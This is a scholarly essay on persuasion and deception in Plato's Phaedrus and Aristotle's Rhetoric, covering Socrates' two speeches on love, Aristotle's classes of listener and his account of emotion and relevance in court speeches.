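Socrates' last demand concerns the medium. He tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention of writing to King Thamus and calls it a drug (*pharmakon*, Gorgias' word) for memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that writing will make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being so. Socrates also compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but stay solemnly silent when questioned, and written words always give the same answer. When critics abuse a text, its author has to defend it. A person who plants words in a learner's soul by talking with him can defend them, and can choose whom to talk to and when to keep quiet.

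Socrates extends his criticism of writing to spoken recitations that leave no room for questions, and Yunis observes that this includes formal speeches. An orator addressing 501 jurors is therefore open to much the same criticism as a book.

Much of this would be good advice for a swindler. He too wants to choose listeners who won't see through him, and to be there to deal with doubts as they come up. If live speech protects listeners, it is because they can stop the speaker and demand an explanation. Werner thinks philosophical conversation comes closest to Plato's ideal art partly because it deals with one person at a time, lets the speaker adjust from moment to moment, and moves to a new step only when both people have agreed on the previous one.

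Socrates' six questions about deception count against relying on question and answer to protect a listener. Phaedrus answered yes to each. If Moore is right that the argument is invalid, Phaedrus accepted a bad argument one step at a time, though he could have asked what "the things that are" meant. Question and answer protects a listener who asks good questions, but it did little for Phaedrus, who enjoys being carried along.

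This part of the dialogue nonetheless contains a moral demand. Near the end, Socrates says that a writer deserves a name like "philosopher" if he knows the truth about his subject, can defend what he has written, and can show how little his writings are worth. Moore, in *'Philosophy' in Plato's Phaedrus*, examines all fourteen remarks about philosophy in the dialogue and concludes that the word refers to conversation aimed at self-improvement and the pursuit of truth. Someone who dodges questions is no longer taking part in that conversation, however persuasive he is. But Socrates requires this of people who want to be philosophers, and Tisias is not trying to be one.

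### Two speeches about love

Asmis gives the fullest case that the true art can't deceive, tracing the change in *psychagogia* from beguiling to guiding. Asmis argues that by the end of the dialogue, rhetoric has become an art of teaching individuals to discover the truth about themselves, and only sham rhetoric beguiles. Tushar Irani reaches a similar view by a different argument. Yunis, however, takes the art to be a general power of moving souls, which a person can have without being a philosopher. All three have to account for Socrates' two speeches, since he composed both and was ashamed of the first.

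In his first speech, Socrates plays a disguised lover who warns a boy against lovers, and he covers his head so that he won't have to look at Phaedrus. Afterwards he calls the speech impious, and says that it and Lysias' speech were pretentious attempts to fool a few little people. Yet when he discusses rhetoric, he uses the speeches as examples of how someone who knows the truth can play with words and mislead his hearers. He also says that his own two speeches, taken together, correctly divided love into a bad kind and a good kind.

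That explains how Socrates' first speech deceives. Its definition of love, as irrational desire for bodily beauty, fits the bad kind of love well enough. Socrates' speaker offers it as a definition of all love, and the boy is meant not to notice the difference. Yunis treats the speech as a clear example of knowledge gained by dialectic and put to a corrupt use. The text supports this reading. Socrates takes back what he said about love and apologises to the god, but he never says that the speech lacked art, and he later praises its method.

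Irani answers that we should read Socrates' two speeches together. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he says that the first contains an important truth about love that seeks only pleasure, the kind of love Phaedrus has for speeches, and that the second praises a love that seeks wisdom. Phaedrus goes wrong by treating them as entries in a contest with Lysias. Moore makes the related point that Socrates can disown a speech without rejecting every claim in it. For example, a jealous lover really would keep a boy away from philosophical friends, as the first speech warns.

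Both observations are fair, but the first speech is dangerous because of the truths in it. A boy who heard only that speech would have learned something accurate about jealous men and then trusted one of them. The two speeches together enlighten a listener who hears both, but Phaedrus nearly missed the second. Socrates was about to cross the river and go home when his divine sign, the inner voice that sometimes held him back, stopped him.

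The second speech ought to be the easy case, since Socrates means it and its advice is good. Irani's account of it in *Plato on the Value of Philosophy* (2017) starts from Socrates' claim, made just before he introduces the charioteer and horses, that the soul moves itself. Sheffield explains in a review of the book that Irani identifies this self-moving element with reason. On this view, a true speaker appeals to the listener's own ability to think, and the listener relies on that ability rather than on someone else's authority. Irani holds that the second speech does this, and that Socrates' regard for other people as reasoners clears him of the charge of trying to dominate them.

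Yunis reads the same speech in almost the opposite way. In his reading, Socrates speaks as though nobody held the other side. He describes this kind of love so vividly that the listener starts to want it, much as erotic poetry arouses the desire it depicts. He doesn't ask the boy to weigh advantages or give formal reasons for preferring it. Yunis thinks Plato doesn't respect the audience's right to judge for itself. On his account, the good speech and a seducer's speech work by similar means, so we have to tell them apart by where they lead the listener.

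The speech does contain one formal argument, a proof of immortality that Moore thinks Socrates made fallacious on purpose, and the details of Moore's case are a problem for both Irani and Yunis. The proof opens with a phrase that can mean "every soul" or "all soul". Phaedrus will hear "every soul", since he wants to know about his own, but Moore argues that the reasoning could support at most a conclusion about "all soul". The word "beginning" also shifts in meaning, from the first stage of any process to an absolute first cause. And Socrates infers that because living bodies move from within, something inside them moves itself, which doesn't follow. As evidence that these errors are deliberate, Moore points out that neither Socrates nor Phaedrus mentions the proof again, and that Socrates later calls most of the speech play.

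If he is right, Socrates deceived Phaedrus in the very speech that Yunis says depends on the listener believing Socrates is completely candid. This is a problem for Irani too, because the suspect proof centres on the claim that the soul moves itself. He could reply that Plato defines the soul the same way in the *Laws*, so Plato probably believed the claim whatever he thought of the argument. Moore says the trap was for Phaedrus' benefit, but if Phaedrus doesn't know he has been taught a lesson, the trap is hard to distinguish from ordinary deception, although Plato's readers may learn from it.

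Irani and Asmis seem right about what Socrates wants for Phaedrus, and Yunis seems right about the art that Socrates describes. The two claims are compatible. In the interview with Fitch, Irani says that Socrates expects people to move themselves rather than trying to move them from outside, and that most of the people he questions in Plato remain unpersuaded. This picture of Socrates is attractive, but the speaker in the five-step procedure is trying to produce conviction. Sheffield raises a related doubt. She points out that the art in the second half of the *Phaedrus* belongs to someone who has knowledge and teaches it, while Socrates regularly denies being a teacher. She adds that Irani's reading makes rhetoric barely recognisable. Sheffield lists Jessica Moss, who also finds the dialogue's unity in soul-leading, among the scholars who think the *Phaedrus* supplies the rhetoric that the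 *Gorgias* only suggested. Yunis is on the same list, so holding that view doesn't commit anyone to thinking that the art is safe.

### A speaker who wishes his listeners harm

The disagreement matters most for a speaker who knows souls perfectly and wants to hurt people. Yunis thinks this speaker has mastered the art, and that our complaint is about his character. He notes that in the *Phaedrus* Plato does not rely on the idea, found in some earlier dialogues, that whoever knows what is right will do it; a soul with an unruly horse can know what is right and still do wrong.

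On Asmis' reading, a speaker who uses his knowledge of souls to deceive practises sham rhetoric. This is awkward, because he can do everything on Socrates' list, including explaining why each speech works on each kind of soul. We can refuse to call him an artist, as we might refuse to call a poisoner a doctor, but that doesn't help the people he deceives.

Irani has a more substantial answer. According to Sheffield, he holds that someone who seeks only to dominate can't attend to another person as an independent seeker of reasons, and so misses the most important fact about the soul. But a good swindler follows his victim's reasoning closely, because he has to know what evidence the victim will ask for and what he will conclude from it. He sees that the victim is a reasoner and exploits it. He lacks respect for the victim, which no amount of knowledge guarantees. Irani's account works better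 as an explanation of why swindling is wrong. The swindler has arranged in advance what his victim will conclude, which would be objectionable even if the conclusion were true and useful. The same objection applies to Socrates if he deliberately gave a bad proof.

Learning the art might also reform the would-be deceiver. Werner quotes Malcolm Heath, who argues that once rhetoric becomes philosophical, its aims are no longer those of ordinary orators. Plato gives this some support, since the student has to study the real nature of things and Socrates thinks that people come to love what they see there. But in the *Symposium*, the brilliant politician Alcibiades says that Socrates makes him ashamed of his life, and that he gives in to the crowd again as soon as he leaves Socrates. Philosophy may reform some of its students, but it would be rash to count on it.

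Werner himself thinks no such speaker could exist. Plato's art requires exact and complete knowledge of the soul, but Socrates says only a god could explain what the soul really is, and he promises mastery only as far as a human being can attain it. Werner therefore reads the art as an ideal that philosophical conversation approaches most closely, and concludes that Plato wants orators to give up oratory for philosophy. On this reading, the second speech also falls short, since Socrates lacks the knowledge of the soul that his art demands.

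This rules out a perfect deceiver, but a swindler only needs to be right about a few people, on one subject, for long enough to get their money. Werner would deny that such partial knowledge is an art, and Plato might well call it a knack, but it can still do a lot of damage. It also isn't obvious that someone must become a philosopher to acquire it. He might learn by trial and error which speeches work on which people, without ever asking what a soul is.

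Moore concludes from the *Phaedrus* that listeners should examine every speech actively, however tidy its reasoning. This is good advice and would help against most speakers. But a speaker who really knew souls would know which listeners were likely to follow it, and he could keep silent around them, since Socrates says that an artful speaker knows when to do so.

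## Why Aristotle studies classes of listener, not individuals

Plato tells speakers to learn every kind of soul but never lists the kinds. Aristotle lists kinds of listener instead, sorting them by age, birth, wealth and power, and in another chapter by the constitution of their city. A speaker can usually find out any of these by looking or asking. Aristotle's reason for basing the theory of rhetoric on groups rather than individuals concerns what can be known, though readers can easily mistake it for a moral limit on how closely a persuader may study someone.

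### Seeing what could persuade

Aristotle defines rhetoric as the ability to see, "in any given case", what means of persuasion are available. Because the skill is in seeing those means, a speaker can master it and still lose. Aristotle compares this to a doctor who gives excellent treatment to a patient who will never be well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, the definition allows for jurors too biased or corrupt for any speech to persuade. It also suits people who only want to assess what others say.

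This definition lets Aristotle answer Plato. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates refused to call rhetoric an art because orators could not state the cause of their effects. Aristotle replies that some people persuade by luck and others by habit, that we can ask why they succeed, and that everyone will agree this inquiry is the work of an art. This shows that an art of rhetoric is possible, and the rest of the book has to show that there is one. Plato had also complained that the orator has no subject of his own, as the doctor has health. Aristotle accepts this and points out that dialectic has none either. His opening sentence calls rhetoric the "counterpart" of dialectic, the same word Plato's Socrates had used when he paired rhetoric with cookery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that students from Plato's school may have taken the line as a provocation or a joke.

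Some of what persuades a jury exists before the speech, such as witnesses, contracts and evidence from torture, and the speaker has only to use it. He must produce the rest himself, and Aristotle recognises three ways of doing so. Through *ethos*, he comes across as credible because of what he says, not because of his existing reputation. Through *pathos*, he puts the listeners into an emotional state that affects their verdict, since friendly people judge differently from hostile ones. Through *logos*, he proves his point or seems to prove it. All three depend on who is listening. A manner that reassures one audience can strike another as evasive, and an argument can't start from a premise that the audience rejects.

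### Socrates, Hippias and Callias

Soon after naming the three means of persuasion, Aristotle remarks that whatever is persuasive is persuasive because it persuades somebody, but he adds that no art theorises about individuals. A medical theorist works out what will help a certain class of patients, not what will cure Socrates or Callias. Likewise, a theorist of rhetoric asks what seems probable to people of a given type, rather than to Socrates or the sophist Hippias.

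Aristotle studies classes of listener because he thinks individuals vary too much for anyone to have systematic knowledge of them. J. H. Freese's closer translation, on the Perseus website, reads "the particular is infinite and cannot be the subject of a true science". Aristotle may mean that there are too many individuals, in which case a man who only ever addressed the same ten councillors would avoid the problem. Or he may mean that each individual has endless features, in which case even one councillor is too much for a theory. W. Rhys Roberts, who translates individual cases as "infinitely various", leans towards the second reading.

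The obstacle to studying individual listeners is ignorance. Aristotle doesn't suggest that studying Hippias closely would be unfair to Hippias. If Aristotle thought so, medicine would be a strange comparison, because nobody supposes that a doctor wrongs Callias by learning all he can about him. Aristotle does hold speakers to moral standards, such as the rule that we must not make people believe what is wrong, but a speaker can follow or break that rule however well he knows his listeners.

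Aristotle uses the same two patients in the first chapter of the *Metaphysics*, his treatise on first causes. Knowing that a remedy helped Callias when he had a certain illness, and then helped Socrates, is experience, while judging that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness is art. But a doctor cures Callias, who happens to be a man, rather than mankind in general, so a doctor with theory and no experience will often fail. Aristotle admits that people with experience alone often do better. He still considers those who have the art wiser, because they know why the remedy works.

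Like a doctor, an orator applies general knowledge to particular people. He can learn from theory that old men tend to be suspicious, but he must see for himself that the man in front of him is old. If he has known that man for twenty years, he may also use everything he has learned about him. Aristotle can therefore define rhetoric by what a speaker sees "in any given case" and still deny that its theory covers individuals, because the limit applies to what a teacher can put into a lecture. By Aristotle's standard, a flatterer who had studied one rich man for years would have no art, though he might persuade that man better than anyone else in the city could. Aristotle doesn't consider what would follow if somebody found a way to know individuals systematically.

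### Starting from the listeners' own opinions

Plato wanted to match kinds of speech to kinds of soul, whereas Aristotle's speaker adapts to his listeners mainly through his choice of premises. Aristotle distinguishes persuading from teaching. A teacher reasons from knowledge of the subject, and some audiences can't be taught that way, however exact that knowledge is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds a reason that applies even to intelligent audiences. Learners have to assume that their teacher isn't cheating them, and a juror has no grounds for assuming this about either side in a lawsuit.

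The speaker must begin from accepted opinions (*endoxa*), views held by everyone, by most people or by the wise. To make a group believe a conclusion, he finds a proposition that the group already accepts and shows that the conclusion follows from it. If the listeners reason tolerably well, they will accept the conclusion as a consequence of what they already thought. He can do this without knowing any of them personally, but he needs to know what people like them believe.

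Aristotle calls a deductive argument of this sort, fitted to a public audience, an enthymeme. His example concerns the athlete Dorieus. To show that Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. The speaker needn't add that the Olympic prize is a crown, because every Greek knows this and supplies it himself. The same argument would not persuade foreigners who had never heard of the games.

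Because of this example, many later writers defined the enthymeme as a syllogism (a formal deduction) with one premise left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* rejects this reading. On its account, Aristotle is advising speakers to choose premises that don't start so far back that listeners lose the connection, and to avoid spelling out what listeners already know. That seems right, since an enthymeme with every premise stated would be tedious but would still be an argument suited to a crowd. Aristotle thinks uneducated speakers do better than educated ones before popular audiences because they keep their arguments simple.

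Most of the premises are only usually true, since people deliberate about matters that could turn out either way. Speakers can also argue from examples. If Dionysius of Syracuse asks for a bodyguard, an opponent can point out that Peisistratus of Athens and Theagenes of Megara made the same request and then became tyrants. Aristotle says that speeches built on examples persuade just as well, though those built on enthymemes get louder applause.

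Maxims, which are general statements about how to live, depend most directly on the audience's existing views. Aristotle says people love to hear someone state as a universal truth what they already believe about their own case, so a man with bad neighbours will agree with anyone who says that nothing is more annoying than having neighbours. The speaker has to guess what views his listeners hold, and on which subjects, and then generalise them. Adding a reason turns a maxim into an argument, or enthymeme, as when "No man is free" is followed by "for all are slaves of money or chance".

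The man with the bad neighbours comes away from the speech worse informed. He knew that two households were bad neighbours, and the speaker has helped him draw a false conclusion about neighbours in general. Aristotle knows that maxims can be untrue, and he says that declaring a thing universally true when it isn't suits a speaker who is stirring up horror or indignation. Accepted opinions give an argument a starting point but don't guarantee that it is sound, and a speaker who always begins from what people think may strengthen their worst opinions.

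### Constitutions, ages and fortunes

To choose premises, a speaker needs to know what different people believe and want. For public affairs, Aristotle puts knowledge of constitutions above every other qualification. Considerations of interest persuade everyone, he says, and people's interest lies in preserving the order they live under. He distinguishes four forms of government, and gives the end that each pursues:

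- democracy pursues freedom
- oligarchy pursues wealth
- aristocracy pursues education and the national institutions
- tyranny, the unlimited form of monarchy, pursues the tyrant's own protection

A speaker who wants a new harbour wall should tell democrats that it will keep them free and oligarchs that it will protect their warehouses.

This classification has an advantage that Aristotle doesn't mention. The 501 jurors in an Athenian court differed in age and fortune, but they all lived under the same democracy, so a speaker could appeal to all of them at once with a premise about freedom. This partly solves the problem of the mixed audience, for which Plato had no solution.

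Aristotle then turns to age. He describes young men as hot-tempered, changeable and hopeful. They love honour, love victory even more, and care little for money. They would rather do a noble deed than a useful one, and they are always sure of themselves. Old men are the opposite in almost every way. They add "perhaps" to everything, expect the worst, hold on to their money and choose the useful over the noble. They live in memory and constantly talk about the past.

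Aristotle says that men in their prime combine the good qualities of the young and the old without their faults. He puts the body's prime between thirty and thirty-five and the mind's at about forty-nine. He was born in 384 BC, so he reached forty-nine while he was still revising these lectures.

Aristotle's portraits of the young and the old are caricatures, but he gives reasons for them, which Plato had demanded but not supplied. Young men trust people because few have cheated them yet. They care little for money because they have not learnt what it is to be without it. Old men are cautious because they have often been deceived. A speaker who knows the reason for a rule can work out when it will fail. A young man whose guardians stole his inheritance, as the orator Demosthenes' guardians did, should be as wary as an old man. Some of Aristotle's other explanations are no use to a speaker,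 such as his claim that young men are hopeful because their blood is warm.

Aristotle turns next to fortune, by which he means birth, wealth and power. Good birth makes men ambitious and inclined to look down even on people as good as their own ancestors. Rich men are insolent and showy, think money can buy anything, and have the character of a "prosperous fool". The newly rich are worse, because they have had no education in riches. Powerful men are more serious than rich ones, because their responsibilities keep them attentive. When they do wrong, they do it on a large scale.

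Aristotle says almost nothing about the poor, the unfortunate and the powerless, except that their characters are the opposites of those of the rich, the fortunate and the powerful. This is careless, because a democratic assembly would have contained many more poor men than rich ones. The rule also fails by his own reasoning. He says rich men treat wealth as the measure of everything, so the poor should care little about it. But he also says young men care little about money because they have never gone without it, which suggests that the poor, who have, do care about it. A speaker who relied on the rule would wrongly assume that a poor audience cared little about money.

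According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, these chapters help a speaker arouse emotions, since each type of listener is prone to different feelings, and they are not Aristotle's account of how a speaker makes himself credible. The second claim needs qualifying, because Aristotle ends the chapter on old men by saying that people always think well of speeches that reflect their own character, and that we can now see how to adapt both our speeches and ourselves to our audiences. "Ourselves" must mean that the speaker should also sound like his listeners, so before old men he should be cautious and say "perhaps". But a young speaker can't win over old men by imitating them in everything, since Aristotle says in the chapter on maxims that maxims suit only elderly speakers and are unbecoming in a young man.

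### One alliance, two audiences

Aristotle never shows how to argue one proposal to different classes of listener, but he gives enough detail for a reader to work it out. Suppose a city is debating an alliance with a smaller neighbour it fought a generation ago. The neighbour asks for help against a king who has conquered everyone else in his path, and it lives largely on grain bought from the city's merchants. A speaker in favour of the alliance addresses an audience of young men and then an audience of old ones.

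| Audience | What they already believe | Fact about the case | What the speaker says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | It is shameful to turn away people who beg for help. | The neighbours have begged for ours. | "We must stand by them, for they came to us as suppliants." |
| Young | The stronger the enemy, the greater the honour of beating him. | The king has never lost a war. | "Let us join them, because nobody has beaten this king yet." |
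| Old | It is better to have a war in someone else's fields than in one's own. | If the neighbours fall, the king will be on our border. | "We should probably help them, or we may be fighting him on our own farms." |
| Old | People keep a promise when breaking it would hurt them. | The neighbours depend on our grain. | "They will keep the treaty, I think, since they cannot eat without us." |

Each spoken argument is an enthymeme. The speaker leaves the general belief unsaid because the listeners can supply it, just as Aristotle's Greeks already knew that the prize at Olympia was a crown. The premises closely follow his portraits of the young and the old, so the young men hear about honour and victory, and the old men about safety and what can be relied on. The class matters a great deal, because the fact about the king's record makes the young men want to fight him but would give the old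 men a strong reason to stay at home.

The maxims would change too. Aristotle says that old men follow the advice of the sage Bias, loving as though they will some day hate and hating as though they will some day love. Before old men, then, the speaker should propose a treaty with a fixed term and hostages on both sides. But in his chapter on maxims, Aristotle mentions a speaker who wins credit by rejecting that attitude and saying that we should treat our enemies as future friends. This would work better with the young men, who trust people easily and do not remember the old war. Since old men enjoy recalling the past, the speaker might also remind them of another city that they refused to help in their youth, and of what happened to it.

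Men in their prime weigh the noble and the useful together, so the speaker could give them all four arguments. The full assembly is harder to address because if he mentions the king's unbeaten record to please the young men, the old men will hear it too, and he may lose as many votes as he gains.

The speeches to the young and the old don't contradict each other. It is true that the neighbours are suppliants and that they need the grain. Someone who heard both speeches would understand the proposal better than someone who heard only one, and perhaps that is a reasonable test of whether a speaker has adapted his case honestly. But the young men have heard nothing about the war's disadvantages, and Aristotle says that young men are easily cheated. An honest speaker could take that remark as a reason to encourage them, but a dishonest speaker could use it to decide whom to approach first.

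### Plato's kinds and Aristotle's classes

Plato proposed to sort people by what their souls are like, which a speaker can discover only by getting to know them, while Aristotle sorts them by circumstances such as age and wealth. In Plato's myth of the gods' followers, a man takes after Zeus or Ares from before his birth, whereas in Aristotle's scheme a young man will grow old and a rich man may lose his money. Circumstances are much easier to see than souls, but they are only a rough guide to what a person thinks. Aristotle says that old men choose the useful over the noble, for example, but Socrates did not, though he was about seventy when an Athenian jury condemned him.

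Plato sets no clear limit on how finely to divide listeners into types, whereas Aristotle stops early. His three ages, combined with good or bad fortune in birth, wealth and power, would yield twenty-four types, or ninety-six across the four constitutions. That number is manageable, but Aristotle never combines the categories, and his portraits conflict when a reader does. His old men cling to their money and his rich men show it off, so a speaker can't tell from them how an old rich man will behave. The speaker would have to learn that by observing one, and Aristotle says theory can't replace such experience.

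The two philosophers also have different audiences in mind. Plato shows his art used only on Phaedrus, who can interrupt. Aristotle assumes an audience of untrained thinkers who can't follow a long chain of reasoning, and his speaker usually talks without a break and learns from the vote how he did. Broad classes of listener suit that speaker, because Plato's finer knowledge of individuals would help him only if he could address the jurors one at a time.

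Aristotle also expects less of his rules than Socrates, who at one point says that the right speech necessarily convinces its kind of soul. Aristotle claims only to describe what people of a type generally think. A speaker can accept exceptions when he needs 251 votes rather than one particular man's agreement.

Aristotle is more willing than Plato to start from common opinion because he trusts it more. He holds that people have a good enough natural instinct for the truth and usually reach it, and that true conclusions are generally easier to prove. If he is right, an orator who argues from the crowd's beliefs will not usually be selling donkeys as horses, as Socrates feared. But the crowd's general reliability gives no protection on a subject where the crowd is wrong, and a speaker who knows what each class believes also knows where it is wrong.

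The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes the *Phaedrus* as a sketch of a philosophical rhetoric and Aristotle's treatise as the working version. That is fair for the theory of argument, but both philosophers' accounts of fitting speeches to listeners are incomplete. Plato doesn't describe the kinds of listener. Aristotle describes his classes in detail and says we can now see how to compose our speeches, but he doesn't compose one.

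Aristotle comes closest to making the connection when he discusses pity. Young men pity out of kindness, because they think everyone is better than he really is and so can't believe a sufferer deserves his misfortune. Old men pity out of weakness, because they imagine the same thing could easily happen to them. A defendant who wants pity from the young should therefore show them he is a decent man, and one who wants it from the old should show how ordinary his life was before the disaster.

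## Emotion and relevance in Aristotle's Rhetoric

Aristotle's advice about winning pity from the young and the old is one application of a general method. In ten chapters of Book II he analyses anger, fear, shame, pity, envy and other emotions one at a time, so that a speaker can arouse or calm them. Yet on the first page of the *Rhetoric* he attacks earlier writers for teaching people to arouse pity and anger, and says that good laws would leave those writers with nothing to say. If he meant both, he must have thought that some ways of moving a listener are a proper part of persuasion and others interfere with the listener's judgement.

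### How a speech produces an emotion

Aristotle defines the emotions as the things that change people's judgements and come with pain and pleasure. Each emotion pushes judgement in a particular direction, so friendly jurors excuse what hostile ones condemn. Jamie Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, contrasts this with a "coffee and cigarettes" view, on which emotion merely makes an audience more alert.

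To arouse an emotion, a speaker has to work through what his listeners believe. Aristotle never sets out a theory of how emotions depend on beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that his definitions presuppose some such connection. If anger is a response to an undeserved slight, anyone who comes to believe he has suffered one will probably get angry, and a speaker can give him that belief. For each emotion, the speaker must know what state of mind people are in when they feel it, toward whom they feel it, and on what grounds. Aristotle says that someone who knew only one or two of these could not arouse the emotion. For example, a juror may be tired and touchy and dislike the defendant's face, but he won't be angry with the defendant until he believes the man has done something wrong.

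A speaker can use the same knowledge to prevent an emotion. Aristotle defines pity as pain at an undeserved misfortune that we might expect to befall us or our friends. A prosecutor who fears that the jurors will pity the accused can present him as someone to envy, since, according to Aristotle, jurors who envy him will not pity him.

### Anger in court

Aristotle defines anger as a painful desire for conspicuous revenge on someone who has conspicuously and unjustifiably slighted us or our friends. It is always directed at a particular person, such as Cleon, and not at mankind. It is also partly pleasant, because the angry man looks forward to his revenge, and nobody aims at what he thinks he can't get. A speaker who wants to make listeners angry must therefore make revenge seem possible, which is easy in court because the jurors can convict.

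Aristotle defines a slight as the active expression of an opinion that something is of no importance. He distinguishes contempt, spite (which frustrates another person's wishes without any gain to oneself) and insolence (which humiliates someone for the pleasure of it). A slight need not do much damage to provoke anger. You may be less angry at a hungry man who steals your purse than at a well-fed one who knocks your hat into the mud for fun.

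Aristotle thinks people are most easily angered when they are already in distress or want something they can't have. A sick man gets angry with those who make light of his illness, and a poor man with those who make light of his poverty. Aristotle says we get angry with people who laugh or jeer at us, and with people who injure us when they have nothing to avenge or gain, since only insolence can explain the injury. We also get angry with people who used to honour us and have stopped, and with inferiors who treat us as though we were beneath them. He adds that a slight hurts more in front of our rivals, people we admire, people whose admiration we want, people we respect and people who respect us. *The Emotions’ Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2010) uses this list to argue that Aristotle's emotions are essentially social, since they concern our standing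 in other people's eyes.

Aristotle ends his chapter on anger by telling the speaker to put his audience in an angry state of mind, and to represent his opponents as the sort of people who provoke anger and as guilty of acts that provoke it. He gives no sample speech, but suppose that a rich young man owes a lame potter for a set of jars. At a festival, in front of other craftsmen, the potter asks for his money. The young man knocks him down, laughs, and walks off with his friends. The potter prosecutes him for insolence, which Athenian law treated as a separate offence from ordinary assault. The defendant can use Aristotle's next chapter, on how people grow calm, to answer him on every point.

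| Heading | The potter's speech | The young man's reply |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | He reminds the jurors how often they have waited for rich men to pay them. | He reminds them that it was a festival and everyone was enjoying himself. |
| Target | He describes a man who has never worked and who laughed at a cripple. | He describes a man distressed at what happened, whose family paid for a warship. |
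| Grounds | The potter had done nothing except ask for his money. | The young man stumbled in the crowd and never meant to touch him. |

The definition limits anger to slights against ourselves or our friends, which is a difficulty for the potter because most of the jurors have never met him. He has to make them think of him as one of their own. This will be easiest with men who also live by their work, so it helps a speaker to know the different classes of listener. But the potter's resemblance to the jurors has no bearing on whether the young man hit him on purpose. Even when there is a good case for anger, the speaker is tempted to stray from the evidence.

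### The bent ruler

In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle seems to forbid appeals to emotion. He says that the writers of handbooks have produced hardly any of the art of rhetoric, because only proofs belong to it and everything else is an accessory. They ignore the enthymeme, the argument suited to a public audience, which he calls the body of proof, and spend their time on matters outside the subject. Slander, pity, anger and similar emotions, he says, are aimed at the juror and have nothing to do with the matter in hand. He argues that moving a juror to anger, envy or pity warps him, like bending a ruler just before using it.

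Aristotle approves of the rule in the Areopagus, the Athenian court that tried homicides, that forbade litigants to speak off the subject. He worries more about courts than about the assembly because citizens in the assembly decide their own affairs, which gives them a reason to stop a speaker who wastes their time. Jurors decide other people's affairs, and some of them, he says, surrender to one of the litigants without really judging.

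Aristophanes had already made fun of such jurors in the *Wasps*, a comedy about an old man addicted to jury service, from which Lauritzen (2014) takes the epigraph of *Persuading Through Pity and Fear*. The old man's son lets him hold a trial at home, with one of the household dogs as defendant, and then brings in the dog's puppies to whimper for mercy, which has some effect on him.

Scholars have explained the apparent conflict between the first chapter and Book II in several ways. Early in the twentieth century, a few suggested that different authors wrote the conflicting passages or that a clumsy editor had joined them. Friedrich Solmsen thought Aristotle wrote the passages at different stages of his development, and others have stressed how Platonic the first chapter sounds. Jonathan Barnes thinks Aristotle wrote one of the two opening chapters to replace the other. Any of these explanations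 could be true of lectures that Aristotle revised over many years. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes, Aristotle's second chapter refers back to his remarks about emotion in the first, and he gives no sign of having changed his mind. Unless an editor added that reference, he saw no contradiction.

Jürgen Sprute proposes that in the first chapter Aristotle describes rhetoric as it would be in a well-governed city, and from the second chapter on as it has to be in ordinary cities. Kennedy prefers this solution. Book III supports it. Aristotle says there that in justice one should fight a case with the facts alone, but that other things matter a great deal because of the corruption of the hearer. On this reading, a speaker learns about anger because he has to deal with bad juries. That may explain some of the advice in Book II, but it doesn't explain why Aristotle counts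 arousing emotion among the three means of persuasion that belong to the art. He had no reason to include it if he thought it always distorted the hearer's judgment.

### Emotion inside the subject

Lauritzen offers a simpler solution, arguing that Aristotle objects only to emotion that arises from something other than the facts at issue. Jurors may well pity the weeping children a defendant parades before them, but the children's tears don't show whether he committed the crime. The jurors' pity does come from something they need to know when the defendant shows that somebody has treated him unjustly.

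Lauritzen finds the same distinction in two Athenian speeches. The first is by Lycurgus, a politician of Aristotle's time who had studied with both Plato and Isocrates. He prosecuted Leocrates for deserting Athens when an enemy threatened it. Lycurgus promises to avoid irrelevance, praises the Areopagus, and complains about defendants who win over jurors with tears. He then tells the jurors he is about to give them good reason for indignation and hatred, and describes Leocrates sailing out of the harbour without pity for the city or shame before its walls. Leocrates said he had left on business, so whether he was a coward was part of what the jurors had to decide.

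The other example is Socrates' trial speech in Plato's *Apology*. Socrates tries to make the jurors trust him and distrust his accuser, but refuses to bring his children into court. He says a juror's job is to judge according to law, not to hand out justice as a favour.

These speeches show that an Athenian could condemn irrelevant emotion and still try to move a jury. They also show how loosely a speaker could apply the rule to himself. Lycurgus ends by telling the jurors that whoever acquits Leocrates condemns his country to death and slavery. One man's acquittal probably would not have enslaved Athens, but Lycurgus seems to have thought this claim as relevant as the rest of his speech.

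Two passages in Aristotle make Lauritzen's reading harder to defend. In the first chapter, Aristotle says that a litigant has only to show whether something happened. Where the law is silent, the juror must decide for himself whether it was important or just. Taken strictly, this means the potter can prove the blow and the laughter but shouldn't tell the jurors how outrageous they were. Lauritzen replies that Lycurgus promises to let the jurors determine how serious the offence was, yet goes on using strong emotional language. This might mean that nobody in Athens saw a conflict, or only that Lycurgus didn't keep his promise.

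The other passage comes from the chapter on calming anger. Aristotle tells the speaker to portray the people the audience is angry with as formidable, as worthy of reverence, as benefactors, as having acted involuntarily, or as deeply distressed at what they did. Only the claim that they acted involuntarily bears directly on guilt. The young man's family once paid for a warship, which is a reason to feel grateful to them but doesn't show that he stumbled, and Lycurgus dismisses appeals to past services as irrelevant. Aristotle recommends them without comment. A record of past help would be relevant in the assembly if citizens were debating whether to forgive an ally. Aristotle may have had such debates in mind, but he doesn't say so.

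### Dow and Rapp on what emotion contributes

Dow and Christof Rapp, who translated the *Rhetoric* into German and wrote a commentary on it, both think Aristotle is consistent, but they disagree about what an emotion does for an argument.

Dow's case begins with the Greek word *pistis*, which Aristotle uses for what belongs to the art of rhetoric. Translators often render it as "means of persuasion". Dow (2010) argues in *Aristotle on the Centrality of Proof to Rhetoric* that this translation would defeat Aristotle's complaint against the handbooks. Irrelevant talk often persuades people, so a writer who taught it would be teaching a means of persuasion. The complaint works only if *pistis* means proper grounds for conviction, because irrelevant material gives no one a good reason to answer a question either way. Dow concludes that, for Aristotle, a speaker who wins by irrelevance has shown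 no skill in rhetoric.

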